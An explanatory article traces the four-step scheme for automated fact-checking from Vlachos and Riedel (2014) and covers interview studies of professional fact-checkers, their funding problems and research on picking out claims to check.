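# The four steps of fact-checking: extracting statements, asking questions, gathering evidence and reaching a verdict

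## The four steps and where the scheme comes from

Fact-checking means establishing whether a claim is true and publishing the result with the evidence. A claim is an assertion about the world that evidence could support or refute. In *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024) give the example that the United States is one of the hosts of the next football World Cup. They consider it an opinion to call some team the best in a tournament. The verdict is the label a checker gives a claim after weighing the evidence, such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence.

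Journalists use "fact-checking" for two jobs. Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, distinguish internal checking, in which a publication's own staff confirm the details of an article before it appears, from external checking, in which an outlet publishes an assessment of something already said in public. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first internal departments in the 1920s. External checking grew with the web. Snopes started in 1995, FactCheck.org in 2003 and PolitiFact in 2007, and by February 2018 an annual census counted 149 nonpartisan operations in 53 countries. Researchers who want to automate fact-checking have drawn heavily on external checking because the outlets publish their verdicts, which provide ready-made examples.

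The scheme of four steps comes from a five-page workshop paper by two computer scientists at University College London. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, defined the task as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. They then looked at how journalists do the work by hand and divided it into stages that a computer might take over one at a time:

1. Extract the statements to check.
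2. Construct appropriate questions about them.
3. Obtain the answers from relevant sources.
4. Reach a verdict using those answers.

They proposed the sequence near the end of the paper, after considering some simpler approaches and finding them inadequate. They did not build a system to carry it out.

### Why a label was not enough

The most direct approach would be to train a program on statements that journalists had already labelled and have it predict the labels of new ones. Vlachos and Riedel thought this unlikely to succeed, because a statement's words alone do not supply the date, the place or the knowledge of the world that a checker needs. A program could instead compare each new statement with earlier fact-checks and copy the verdict of the closest match, as the *Washington Post*'s Truth Teller did. This catches repetitions and paraphrases but cannot check new claims. A third approach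 would treat a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, as the source of all true statements. One of Vlachos and Riedel's examples, a congressman's remark that Crimea belonged to Russia until 1954, could probably be checked this way, but a claim that requires a calculation could not.

Their main objection to all of these approaches was that none gives reasons a reader could follow. Vlachos and Riedel argued that people would trust a system's verdict only if it came with an analysis like the one a journalist writes, and that working through questions and answers would produce one. They did not test this on readers, so it is an argument about what people ought to accept. Researchers still find it persuasive, however. Twelve years later, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint in *SoK*, a review of 121 works. They say automated checkers generally leave no independently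 checkable record of which document decided the verdict, so a confident mistake looks exactly like a correct answer.

The emphasis on questions comes from an earlier paper, *Computational Journalism*, in which Cohen, Li and colleagues (2011) pointed out that database researchers had mostly worked on answering questions, whereas for journalists finding a question worth asking often matters more. They observed that many factual statements in the news describe a database query and its result in plain English. If each statement came with its data source and query, a computer could rerun the query and a reader could change it.

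Their example shows why checkers need to alter the question. In a 2007 debate, Rudy Giuliani claimed that adoptions in New York City had risen by 65 to 70 percent while he was mayor. The city's children's agency had made a similar claim by comparing the total for 1996–2001 with the total for 1990–1995. Yearly figures showed that adoptions began to slow in 1998 and kept slowing until 2006. Rerunning the agency's comparison would not have revealed this, because the choice of periods hid it, so a checker had to ask a different question of the same data.

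### Old tasks and a new one

Part of the scheme's appeal was that most of it looked familiar to researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Vlachos and Riedel matched extraction to sentence classification, in which a program sorts sentences into categories, here those to check and those to leave alone. For answers held in a database, they named the existing task of semantic parsing, which turns an ordinary sentence into a formal query that the database can run. For answers found in text, they named information extraction, which pulls out facts. For the verdict, they proposed a version of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, based on formal logic.

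Question construction had no such counterpart, and they called it a novel task. They expected a program to parse the statement into a logical form and rearrange that form into a question. Because few people had worked on anything similar, they thought the program would need to learn from examples written by people, possibly paid workers online.

Fact-checking differs from textual entailment, which normally starts with both texts, because the system has to find the second text itself, on any subject that a politician may bring up. The scheme also has no separate step for judging whether a source is trustworthy. In *Automated Fact Checking*, a survey of later work, Thorne and Vlachos (2018) noted that journalists treat this as a necessary first stage, which they call verification, but that automated approaches rarely consider it. Most researchers had simply assumed that a source such as Wikipedia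 was reliable.

### The first dataset

To compare systems, researchers need a test collection, which is a set of examples with human-made answers that they use to train or score programs. Vlachos and Riedel assembled a small one from the fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4 and from PolitiFact in the United States. For each statement they recorded the date, the speaker, the verdict and the web address. The outlets used different rating scales, so Vlachos and Riedel converted the verdicts to five grades: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false and false. They preferred grades to a plain true or false because many of the statements were neither.

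They examined 221 fact-checked statements and kept 106. They left out statements about causes, such as whether a particular law deserved credit for a statistic, and statements about the future, such as speculation about oil prices. They also left out statements they did not consider to be about facts, such as whether a politician supports a certain policy. They excluded others because the journalist had relied on material that was not online, such as personal communications, or because a key term like "social mobility" has no agreed definition.

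So more than half of the statements journalists had chosen to check fell outside the task. The boundary was also a matter of judgement. Thorne and Vlachos later listed position statements, such as claims that a politician supported a policy, among the types suitable for automated checking. A system that succeeded on the 106 would still have shown that it could do only a narrower job than journalists do.

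The scoring planned for the dataset also did not fully fit the argument for the four steps. Vlachos and Riedel wanted an analysis behind every verdict, but they found it too difficult to specify the correct analysis of a statement, so they restricted the scoring to the verdict label. They also removed the journalists' written analyses because the tone revealed the verdict, as when one analysis remarked on the "handy effect" of a statistic. The collection therefore held statements, verdicts and links to sources, but no questions. Thorne and Vlachos judged it too small to train systems on. Its sources ranged from spreadsheets to PDF reports, and nothing in it marked which part of a document was relevant to the claim.

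Scoring a system takes more than counting correct answers, above all where a program has to pick a few items out of many. Precision is the share of the items it picked that are right. Recall is the share of the right items that it found. Suppose a speech contains 20 sentences worth checking, and a program flags 25 sentences, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.6, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1:

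F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.67. A program that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall, but its poor precision would lower its F1. For verdicts, researchers often calculate F1 for each label and average the results. This average, called macro F1, keeps a system from scoring well just by favouring the most common label.

### One sentence, several answers

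One statement that Vlachos and Riedel reproduced illustrates the steps. In December 2013 George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament, "Real household disposable income is rising." Channel 4 FactCheck described the claim as "a difficult one to call".

**Extracting the statement.** The sentence is a good candidate for checking because it concerns the present and official statistics cover it. But the speech was one side of an argument about living standards, in which the opposition Labour party was saying that working people were £1,600 a year worse off. In *Living standards*, a presentation for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Phillips (2013) asked whether both statements could be true and answered "Sort of". Labour had compared average weekly earnings in May 2010 and September 2013. Earnings had risen by 5.8% and prices by 12.7%, a real fall in earnings of £31 a week.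 Osborne had chosen a broader measure, and a checker who extracts only his sentence accepts that choice, at least to begin with.

**Constructing questions.** One question is what the measure includes. Full Fact's *Are disposable incomes rising as the Prime Minister claims?* describes it as the total income of the country's households after direct taxes such as income tax. It includes wages, benefits, interest on savings and dividends, and "real" means that statisticians have adjusted it for inflation. The harder question is what "is rising" means, because the sentence doesn't specify a period or whether it refers to the total or the amount per person. If the population is growing, the total can rise while the amount per person falls.

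**Obtaining the answers.** Channel 4 FactCheck tried four ways of comparing periods, and Phillips supplied the figures per person. The table shows them side by side.

| Question put to the statistics | Answer | Was income rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Did it grow in the latest known quarter, the second of 2013? | It grew | Yes |
| Did it grow over the latest two quarters? | It fell by 0.1% | No |
| Were the latest four quarters above the four before them? | They were lower | No |
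| Was 2012 above 2011? | It was higher | Yes |
| Did income per person grow in 2012? | It grew by 0.9%, against 1.6% for the total | Yes |
| Would it grow in 2013, on the official forecast? | The total by 0.5%; per person it would fall by 0.1% | Depends on the measure |

Even the best-documented of these answers was somewhat uncertain. Channel 4 FactCheck, in an earlier article, put growth in 2012 at 1.4%, Full Fact put it at about 1.5% and Phillips at 1.6%. Statistical offices revise such figures, which may explain the differences. Phillips also questioned how well the measure captures living standards. Analysts more often use a large household survey for that purpose. It showed that median income fell by 5.8% between 2009–10 and 2011–12, but it did not yet cover 2013, so it could not show whether income "is rising".

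**Reaching a verdict.** Two of Channel 4's four comparisons favour Osborne and two go against him, and all four are reasonable. Channel 4 FactCheck rated the sentence on its own scale from fact to fiction, and Vlachos and Riedel translated the rating as "half true". They explained that different but reasonable readings of the same data lead to different conclusions. A system that asked only about 2012 would have returned "true", and one that asked only about the latest four quarters would have returned "false". Both could have cited accurate official figures. The verdict in this case depends more on which questions are asked than on the search for data or the reasoning at the end.

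### How later researchers divided the work

Later researchers most often left out the question step. Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab*, the report of a competition for fact-checking systems, listed all four steps in their review of earlier work, but their own diagram goes straight from finding and tidying up claims to checking them. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, used three stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. They credited the 2014 paper with identifying claims, finding evidence and producing verdicts, but did not mention questions, although Vlachos had co-written that paper. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reduces the "classical simplified pipeline" to two parts, one that retrieves documents and one that predicts the verdict.

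Question-asking did not disappear altogether, and AVeriTeC, a later test collection, brought written questions back. Elsewhere, it became part of a neighbouring step, often done by a language model. Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read, write and, with tools, search. In *KI4Demokratie* (2025), a platform for monitoring political debate, a language model writes a search query for Google News. In the benchmark from *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model breaks a complex claim into smaller ones as part of claim extraction. These methods only partly replace asking questions. A query built from Osborne's sentence would find income figures, but it would not by itself make anyone compare several periods.

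Other researchers added steps. Vlachos and Riedel had treated matching a new claim against earlier fact-checks as a limited shortcut, but it later became a separate stage. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, placed it directly after the choice of claims, reasoning that misleading claims keep returning in new wording and one article can cover many repeats. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the addition to practice rather than theory.

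Guo and colleagues had included the written explanation in verification, alongside the verdict. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists it separately, as the last of four "core" tasks after claim detection, evidence retrieval and the verdict, so there are again four steps, though not the same four. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) went further and asked competitors to generate a complete fact-checking article. Fact-checkers had counted publication as part of the job earlier. In *The State of Automated Factchecking*, written for the British charity Full Fact, Babakar and Moy (2016) divided the process into monitoring, spotting claims, checking them, and creating and publishing the result.

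The longest list is the nine-stage routine that Kekatos and colleagues compiled from studies of professional fact-checkers: monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. They found that automated systems largely lack two of these stages, "correct" and "construct". "Correct" means revising a published verdict when the evidence changes. "Construct" means making the claim checkable by specifying details such as the period, the population and the measure. Osborne's sentence did not specify the period, and that alone was enough to change the verdict from true to false. Vlachos and Riedel had hoped to fill such gaps by asking questions, a step that would do much of what "construct" does.

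## How fact-checkers work and where their time goes

In five studies published between 2020 and 2025, researchers asked fact-checkers to describe their work, and the answers show how well the four steps fit the job. Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020) draws on a survey and on interviews with staff at 19 organisations around the world, held in February and March 2020. Juneja and Mitra interviewed 26 people from 16 organisations on four continents, including copy editors and social media managers, for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022). Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues spoke to eight people at Full Fact and a mainstream British news organisation for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers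 from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations, then surveyed 24 people across 20 European countries. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein held ten interviews with fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024.

The findings agree on many points, but the samples overlap. Full Fact published the first study and was one of its subjects. Its staff also took part in the studies by Juneja and Mitra and by Procter and colleagues. AFP, Africa Check, Maldita.es and PesaCheck appear in both of the largest samples. Facebook paid for the Full Fact report, in which Full Fact urged other internet companies to pay fact-checkers, as Facebook did.

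### From pitch to publication

Juneja and Mitra describe the process most fully. A fact-checker watches social media and public speeches, picks out a claim and pitches it to an editor with a plan for checking it. If the editor agrees, the fact-checker saves a copy of the post, because people often delete claims once someone has debunked them, and looks for the original source. The fact-checker then researches the claim using experts, official data and tools that trace images, chooses a label and writes the report. Two or three copy editors review the report in turn, and a social media manager distributes it. If the claim is false, the organisation also asks whoever made it for a correction.

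Fact-checkers extract statements, gather evidence and reach verdicts in the order that Vlachos and Riedel gave, but the question step is harder to find in their work. PolitiFact and PesaCheck each give their writers five standard questions, but these are the same for every claim and cover where it appeared, who made it and why it matters. Questions about what a particular claim means tend to come up in conversation. One fact-checker told Procter and colleagues about a magazine article in which a well-known author had written that vaccines can't stop coronavirus spreading. This could mean that vaccination does not prevent every infection, which is true, or that it makes no difference to the spread, which the fact-checker could show to be false. The rest of the article suggested the second meaning. Much of Vlachos and Riedel's second step involves working out what a claim means, and here the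 team did this while still deciding whether the claim was worth checking.

Choosing which claims to check takes more effort than the word "extract" suggests. A news editor gave Procter and colleagues three tests: how far a claim has spread, how much harm it could do, and whether a fact-check would only give it more publicity. These tests can conflict. A programme on national television had claimed that 90% of people in hospital with Covid were unvaccinated, when the fact-checker put the real figure at about 36%. The team checked the claim even though the likely harm was low, because the advice it supported, to get vaccinated, was sound. Commercial pressure also affects selection. Some of Full Fact's interviewees had monthly targets, for example under their contracts with Facebook, which made straightforward claims attractive.

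Fact-checkers also go back over earlier steps:

- They look for evidence before committing to a claim, and drop it if no usable data exist.
- They return to claims they had set aside. One organisation watched claims about the drug ivermectin for months and took them up only when people began rushing out to buy it.
- Copy editors send drafts back with questions about the evidence. An American journalist told Warren and colleagues that she had repeated one fact-check about seven times, once for each new draft.
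- Some checks need reopening after publication. Aos Fatos, in Brazil, searched a ministry database for an actress who was said to be drawing a state pension and did not find her. The database turned out to be incomplete, and Aos Fatos had to withdraw the article and apologise.

A system that passes each claim forward once, from extraction to verdict, has no way to do any of this.

Hrckova and colleagues added three stages to the version of the process that AI researchers commonly use: monitoring the online space, communicating with other fact-checkers to avoid duplicate work, and disseminating the result, which they took to include searching for other copies of the same false claim. Editing should be included too. Full Fact's editor told Procter and colleagues that at least three people work on every article, and as many as eight or ten on a complex one. Full Fact found that one other organisation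 had up to six layers of editing and that another required at least four editors to vote for a draft.

### Hours of work and weeks of waiting

None of the five research teams timed a fact-check from start to finish. Procter and colleagues had planned to watch the work moment by moment, but the pandemic prevented this, so they held interviews instead. An older study, the Reuters Institute's *The Rise of Fact-Checking Sites in Europe*, included visits to fact-checkers in eight countries in 2016. But the best available evidence on how long the work takes is scattered remarks about single stages.

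| Stage | What fact-checkers reported | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | PolitiFact spent up to a day a week choosing which pages to watch | Full Fact |
| Finding claims | Maldita.es received 1,500 to 2,000 messages a day early in Spain's lockdown | Full Fact |
| Tracing a claim's origin | "50% of the work", according to Africa Check in Senegal | Full Fact |
| Waiting for an institution to reply | A week or two in Senegal; sometimes over a month in Mexico | Full Fact |
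| Using freedom of information laws | Delays of months | Full Fact |
| Reviewing a draft | Nearly as much work as writing it | Procter and colleagues |
| Finding other copies of a claim | "About half of our time", according to one European fact-checker | Hrckova and colleagues |

The figures cannot be added up. Two people in different organisations each named a different task as half of the job, and neither had kept a record. The table also mixes working time with waiting time. A fact-checker who waits two weeks for a ministry to reply can work on something else, so the wait delays the verdict but takes few working hours. Sorting through thousands of messages takes many hours even if every verdict comes out promptly. An organisation needs to reduce the sorting if it wants to publish more checks, and the waiting if it wants to publish them sooner.

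Full Fact reported that fact-checkers widely saw monitoring, the work of finding claims to check, as the hardest part of the process. Facebook gave its partners "the queue", a list of posts that users had reported or software had flagged. It could hold more than a thousand items, including advertisements and music videos. Some staff regularly watched eight-minute videos to see whether they contained a checkable claim. One interviewee estimated that about 30% of the claims in the queue were checkable, up from none a year earlier. The queue also worked better in some languages than in others. Africa Check's South African office might see a thousand items in English and 50 in isiZulu.

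The long waits come mostly at the evidence stage, which Warren and colleagues' interviewees regarded as the core of the job. They wanted primary sources such as court documents, official statements and raw data, and often had to ask someone for them. Full Fact's staff went through thirteen government press offices while looking into a claim about a bath product. Ellinika Hoaxes, in Greece, was used to slow and evasive replies and could hardly believe that the German interior ministry had answered its German colleagues within hours. The same step can therefore take an afternoon in one country and a month in another. A faster search engine would do little to shorten these waits, because fact-checkers are waiting for other people to reply.

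Organisations also differ in how much they rely on outside experts. At the news organisation that Procter and colleagues studied, fact-checkers spoke to experts by default, preferably more than one, because they thought this protected the organisation's reputation for impartiality. Full Fact's staff usually started with documents and called an expert if the subject was technical or unfamiliar. Finding the right expert could be slow. When claims about 5G phone masts first appeared, the news organisation's journalists had to search online for the relevant industry bodies. By late 2021, they had a list of people they trusted on Covid.

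Hrckova and colleagues tried to rank the problems numerically. In their survey, respondents rated how often they did each of 13 tasks, from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day), and how difficult they found it, from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the medians, the middle ratings for each task:

importance = median frequency × median difficulty

The highest possible score was 30. The biggest problems were in monitoring and verification, particularly searching for evidence in official documents, videos and statistics. The formula does not include duration, so a five-minute irritation that comes up every day can outrank a request that takes a month. The researchers also chose the 13 tasks partly because AI tools could feasibly help with them, so the ranking is more useful to toolmakers than to anyone trying to work out how fact-checkers spend their time.

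Self-reports may also understate the time fact-checkers spend reaching a verdict. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees struggled to explain how they decided and spoke of instinct. If a verdict forms gradually during the research, fact-checkers are unlikely to count the time it takes. Hindsight may also make the steps interviewees describe seem more orderly than they were. One Polish editor said that research can be chaotic, while the published story has to go step by step.

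Some organisations may already have better data on where fact-checkers' time goes. Juneja and Mitra found that some track each fact-check on a Trello board, a shared online display where staff move a card between columns as the work advances. One board had separate columns for three rounds of copy-editing, final review and publication. The dates of those moves would show how long drafts stay at each stage, but not how many hours people worked on them. The dates may also be unreliable, since one editor complained that anybody could move a card anywhere.

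### Help with searching, doubts about verdicts

Full Fact asked fact-checkers which technology would be most useful, and the 47 who answered favoured a tool that finds claims and shows how widely each is spreading. A news editor told Procter and colleagues that early warning of a claim about to go viral would be the "golden goose". Fact-checkers also wanted help with evidence, including searchable transcripts of videos, lists of possible experts and a way to search everyone's previous fact-checks at once.

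Fact-checkers found their existing tools useful, but the tools had not transformed their work. A *Washington Post* editor told Juneja and Mitra that one alert service had helped identify something to check perhaps ten times in a few years. A program at Full Fact sorted the previous day's British news into a list of claims that took a few minutes to read. It had led to two or three published checks in recent months. The data scientist who described the program had refused to let it predict which claims were worth checking, because his colleagues could spend hours debating a single one.

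Fact-checkers were much more doubtful about automating verdicts. Some thought computers could not do it. One of Juneja and Mitra's interviewees pointed out that politicians rarely repeat a claim in the same words and that a word or two can change its meaning. Others accepted that a machine could check a claim about the current inflation rate, but thought such claims were a tiny share of the total. Mistakes also do more harm at this stage, because a wrong verdict damages an organisation whose business is correcting other people, while a poor suggestion from a claim-finding tool wastes a few minutes. Six of the ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed used AI to look for claims, and most felt no need to know how it worked, but they wanted to see the sources and reasoning behind a verdict.

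There was also less demand for tools that judge claims. Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees did not see judging a claim as a problem, and the researchers concluded that fact-checkers enjoyed it. The interviews are good evidence of what fact-checkers would adopt, but weaker evidence of what a machine could do, because fact-checkers have an obvious interest in keeping the most skilled part of their job.

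By 2024 some fact-checkers were using software for one narrow kind of verdict, whether a picture, video or recording was AI-generated. They did not rely on it completely. Several ran the same file through more than one detector, and one fact-checker asked how 65% confidence was supposed to differ from 74%. A detector that gave reasons for flagging a file, for instance by marking the frames where the lips moved wrongly, would have been more useful to them, partly because they could have shown those frames to readers.

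No comparable interviews from 2025 or 2026 show whether attitudes have changed. The doubts about ability are the most likely to be out of date. Six of Warren and colleagues' ten interviewees described bad experiences using chatbots such as ChatGPT to look for evidence, but those were the chatbots of mid-2024 or earlier. The demand for visible reasoning depends less on how good the models are. The code of principles described in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) requires members to document their checks thoroughly enough for others to replicate them, so a correct verdict without its sources would still break the rule. *The collapse of trust in facts* (Watt and Riedlinger, 2026) makes a similar objection to AI detectors, whose confidence scores readers can't question the way they can question a fact-checker's sources.

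### Small teams, lost contracts and unchecked claims

Most fact-checking organisations are small. Full Fact found that even the bigger ones rarely had more than ten people on their fact-checking teams, and nine of the 21 organisations in Hrckova and colleagues' survey had fewer than ten employees altogether. If every article needs a writer and two other people, such a team can work on only a few articles at once. La Silla Vacía, in Colombia, closed its WhatsApp tip line because it could not keep up with the requests. The interviews give no reliable figure for how many checks an organisation publishes in a year.

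They also don't establish how often two organisations check the same claim, which would require someone to compare their archives. They do show why duplication is hard to avoid. Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees knew about only some of the checks that others had published, and one said the most cumbersome part of the work was finding out whether a claim had already been checked. Some duplication is useful, though. In 2019 an anti-vaccine story appeared on Facebook in French a week after PolitiFact had debunked it in English, and French-speaking readers still needed an answer. Eastern European fact-checkers look to Western European checks because many false claims reach them from the west.

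Other claims are never checked. The Central European teams concentrated on text and Facebook because they lacked the staff to cover more. In parts of Africa, fact-checkers dropped claims because the official figures did not exist or were years out of date. A Kenyan interviewee told Juneja and Mitra in 2020 that the country's last demographic health survey dated from 2014.

All of these interviews took place before Meta, Facebook's owner, announced in January 2025 that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025), nearly 160 projects took part in Meta's programme early that year, about a third of all active projects in the world. Participants surveyed by the International Fact-Checking Network said the programme provided about 45% of their income on average. The network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report*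 (2025) shows that 71.6% of organisations had budgets below $500,000 in 2024, and about 40% had less than $100,000.

A year later the network surveyed its members again, and 141 organisations in 71 countries answered. *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis and 22.6% called themselves sustainable. Grants had overtaken Meta as the largest average source of income, at 46.2%. An article listed on Poynter's *International Fact-Checking Day* page reports that layoffs rose and coverage narrowed during 2025. Even so, 62% of the surveyed organisations said their audiences had grown. The true picture is probably somewhat worse, because organisations that had already closed could not answer the survey.

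Watt and Riedlinger write that other platforms followed Meta in withdrawing money and practical support. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) found that projects were still closing because of funding pressure but that most had survived. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a similar mood at the profession's annual conference in June, where the network's director said that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models. Closures can be hard to identify. The Duke Reporters' Lab notes that *The Dispatch*, a conservative American site, had published only one item in its fact-check section since October. Its editor said that other articles had contained fact-checks without the label and that he hoped to restart the section.

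Fact-checkers have lost tools as well as money. An outlet that leaves Meta's programme loses access to its queue of claims as well as the fee. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a free service that many fact-checkers had used to see which posts were spreading. TweetDeck, which did a similar job for Twitter, moved behind a paywall in 2023. Even in 2020, when fact-checkers still had all three tools, they told Full Fact that monitoring was the hardest part of their work.

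## Picking out the statements to check

Since 2014, researchers have divided the first step, extracting the statements to check, into four tasks, each with its own test collections and scoring method.

| Task | Input | Output | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting checkable statements | A sentence or short post | "Checkable" or "not checkable" | Accuracy or F1 |
| Ranking by check-worthiness | A speech or debate | Its sentences in order of priority | Mean average precision |
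| Claim normalisation | A messy social media post | One clear statement | METEOR, which compares wording |
| Splitting | A long text, often a chatbot's answer | A list of single statements | How faithful the statements are and how much of the text they cover |

Few systems need all four. Those that check debates mainly need the first two, those that check rambling Facebook posts need the third, and those that check a chatbot's answers need the fourth.

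### Sorting and ranking debate sentences

According to Atanasova and colleagues, the first program to look for check-worthy claims was ClaimBuster. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, trained it on American election debates, which people had sorted sentence by sentence into three classes. The poster version of *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* has an example of each:

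- **Non-factual:** "But I think it's time to talk about the future."
- **Unimportant factual:** "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant."
- **Check-worthy factual:** "He voted against the first Gulf War."

*A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) separates the last two classes by whether the general public would want to know if the sentence is true, so the annotators had to guess what other people would care about. In all, 374 people labelled 20,788 sentences. The researchers kept only the labels from the 86 best annotators and settled differences by majority vote, which left 20,617 sentences.

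ClaimBuster scored each sentence using features such as its words, its sentiment and the names in it, so it could rank sentences as well as classify them. Its developers tried it on the 2016 presidential debates and compared the topics of its high-scoring sentences with the topics that CNN and PolitiFact had checked. This is a fairly weak test, because a program could pick sentences about the economy as often as PolitiFact does and still pick different ones.

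The CheckThat! lab, an annual competition for fact-checking systems, set a stricter test in 2018. Entrants received transcripts from the 2016 campaign and later speeches, and had to predict which sentences FactCheck.org had challenged. In one exchange Hillary Clinton said her husband had done "a pretty good job in the 1990s", and Donald Trump replied, "Well, he approved NAFTA." Only Trump's sentence counted as check-worthy. In total, 282 of the 8,946 sentences did, or about 3%.

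The organisers scored each ranking by its average precision:

average precision = sum of the precision at each rank that holds a check-worthy sentence / number of check-worthy sentences

Suppose a speech has two check-worthy sentences and a program ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/4 at the fourth, so average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. The mean of this score over all the transcripts is the mean average precision.

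The winning entry scored 0.13 in English, and the best unofficial run scored 0.18. Random ordering scored 0.05, and a simple baseline that used only words and short phrases scored 0.12. The winner's first choice was right in three of the seven test transcripts, but only about one in seven of its top ten choices was right, so a fact-checker would still have had to read the whole debate.

The organisers' definition of a check-worthy sentence may have kept the scores down. They counted a sentence as check-worthy only if FactCheck.org had disputed it, so an important claim that was true could count as a wrong pick. A system trained on these labels learns partly to guess which claims are false.

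The lab has since moved on to other tasks. Alam, Struß and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*, list four for that year, of which the closest to check-worthiness was telling subjective sentences from objective ones. None of the three tasks in 2026 covers check-worthiness either, although Struß and colleagues write that experts have repeatedly stressed how much it matters to them. The lab's recent results therefore can't show how well current models would rank the statements in a debate.

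### Deciding whether a statement can be checked

Many researchers now ask the narrower question of whether a statement can be checked. This is still partly circular. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga point out that checking depends on available evidence, and nobody knows whether there is any until they have searched. Most detection tasks leave this problem out and use only the sentence itself, although fact-checkers often look for data first.

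Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *ContextClaim*, moved some of the searching forward. Their system works in four stages:

1. It finds the names of people, places and organisations in the statement.
2. It looks up each name in Wikipedia and keeps the extract that fits the statement best.
3. A language model condenses the extracts into a summary of about 150 words.
4. A classifier reads the statement and the summary and decides whether the statement is checkable.

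One example is the tweet "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now". It looks specific, but background information shows that Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters. In another tweet, a nurse complains that Lindsey Graham got a vaccine first. Wikipedia shows that Graham is a real public figure, so this claim is more likely to be checkable.

The gains were uneven. With summaries written by GPT-4o, F1 improved in 14 of 20 combinations of model, training method and dataset. On tweets about Covid-19, the best version reached 79.3% accuracy, against 76.1% for the winner of the 2022 CheckThat! task. The test had only 251 tweets, so the difference is about eight tweets. On sentences from political speeches, the best version beat an earlier system by 86.5% to 86.3%, a difference of one or two sentences in 816.

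The errors suggest that background helped so little because a Wikipedia article can confirm that a person exists without showing whether a particular statement about them is checkable. When the researchers gave summaries to Llama 3, a small open model, it missed 7 checkable tweets instead of 23, but its false alarms rose from 71 to 86. One of the false alarms they examined was "The bold move by POTUS to impose vaccine mandates will save countless lives", an opinion about a real person. Human raters gave the GPT-4o summaries 2.93 out of 3 for relevance but only 1.62 for usefulness in deciding whether a claim was checkable.

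The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one may recognise a cartoon character without Wikipedia. But to find out whether anyone had published the date of Graham's vaccination, a system would still have to search for evidence about the claim itself, which is most of the third step.

### Rewriting a post as a claim

Claims are harder to pick out of social media posts than debate transcripts, because posts mix assertions with jokes, hashtags and rhetorical questions. A checker first has to work out what the post claims. Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov named this task claim normalisation in *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023). They collected 6,388 posts and the short versions fact-checkers had written of them. One post calls cyanocobalamin a synthetic form of vitamin B12 and tells readers to throw their supplements away. The fact-checkers' version is "Cyanocobalamin,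 the most common form of Vitamin B12, is toxic."

The amount of text to cut from a post varies greatly between languages. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) found that in the data for the 2025 CheckThat! task, Tamil posts averaged 26 words and Czech posts averaged 332. The normalised claims averaged 9 to 20 words, depending on the language.

Shortening a post can also change what it claims. Another post in the 2023 collection says that cooking with aluminium foil can contaminate food, and that raised aluminium levels are linked to osteoporosis and Alzheimer's disease. The fact-checkers' version says that cooking in foil causes Alzheimer's. Showing a cause takes different evidence from showing a link, so a checker could reasonably support the post and refute the rewritten claim.

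CheckThat! Lab (2025) lists normalisation as a new task that year. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) reports that 18 teams entered. The task covered 20 languages, seven without training examples. The organisers scored entries with METEOR, a measure borrowed from machine translation. METEOR matches the words of a system's answer to those of the reference answer, counting exact matches, words with the same stem and synonyms (*AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025*, 2025).

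The best English entry scored 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for the organisers' baseline. The best scores in other languages ranged from 0.63 in Tamil to 0.13 in Korean, which had no training examples.

It is hard to tell from these scores how useful the extracted claims are. METEOR measures similarity of wording, so a good claim in different words can score badly, while adding "not" to a claim reverses its meaning but barely lowers its score. Some of the reference answers are also poor. One French answer reads, in translation, "Born during the landslide in Bafoussam", without mentioning who was born. In one English post, the writer argues that decades of research have produced no vaccine for HIV, cancer or the common cold, so people should be wary of one for Covid. The reference answer is only advice, that vaccines for those diseases "should deter you" from getting the Covid vaccine,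 and it omits the point that those vaccines do not exist.

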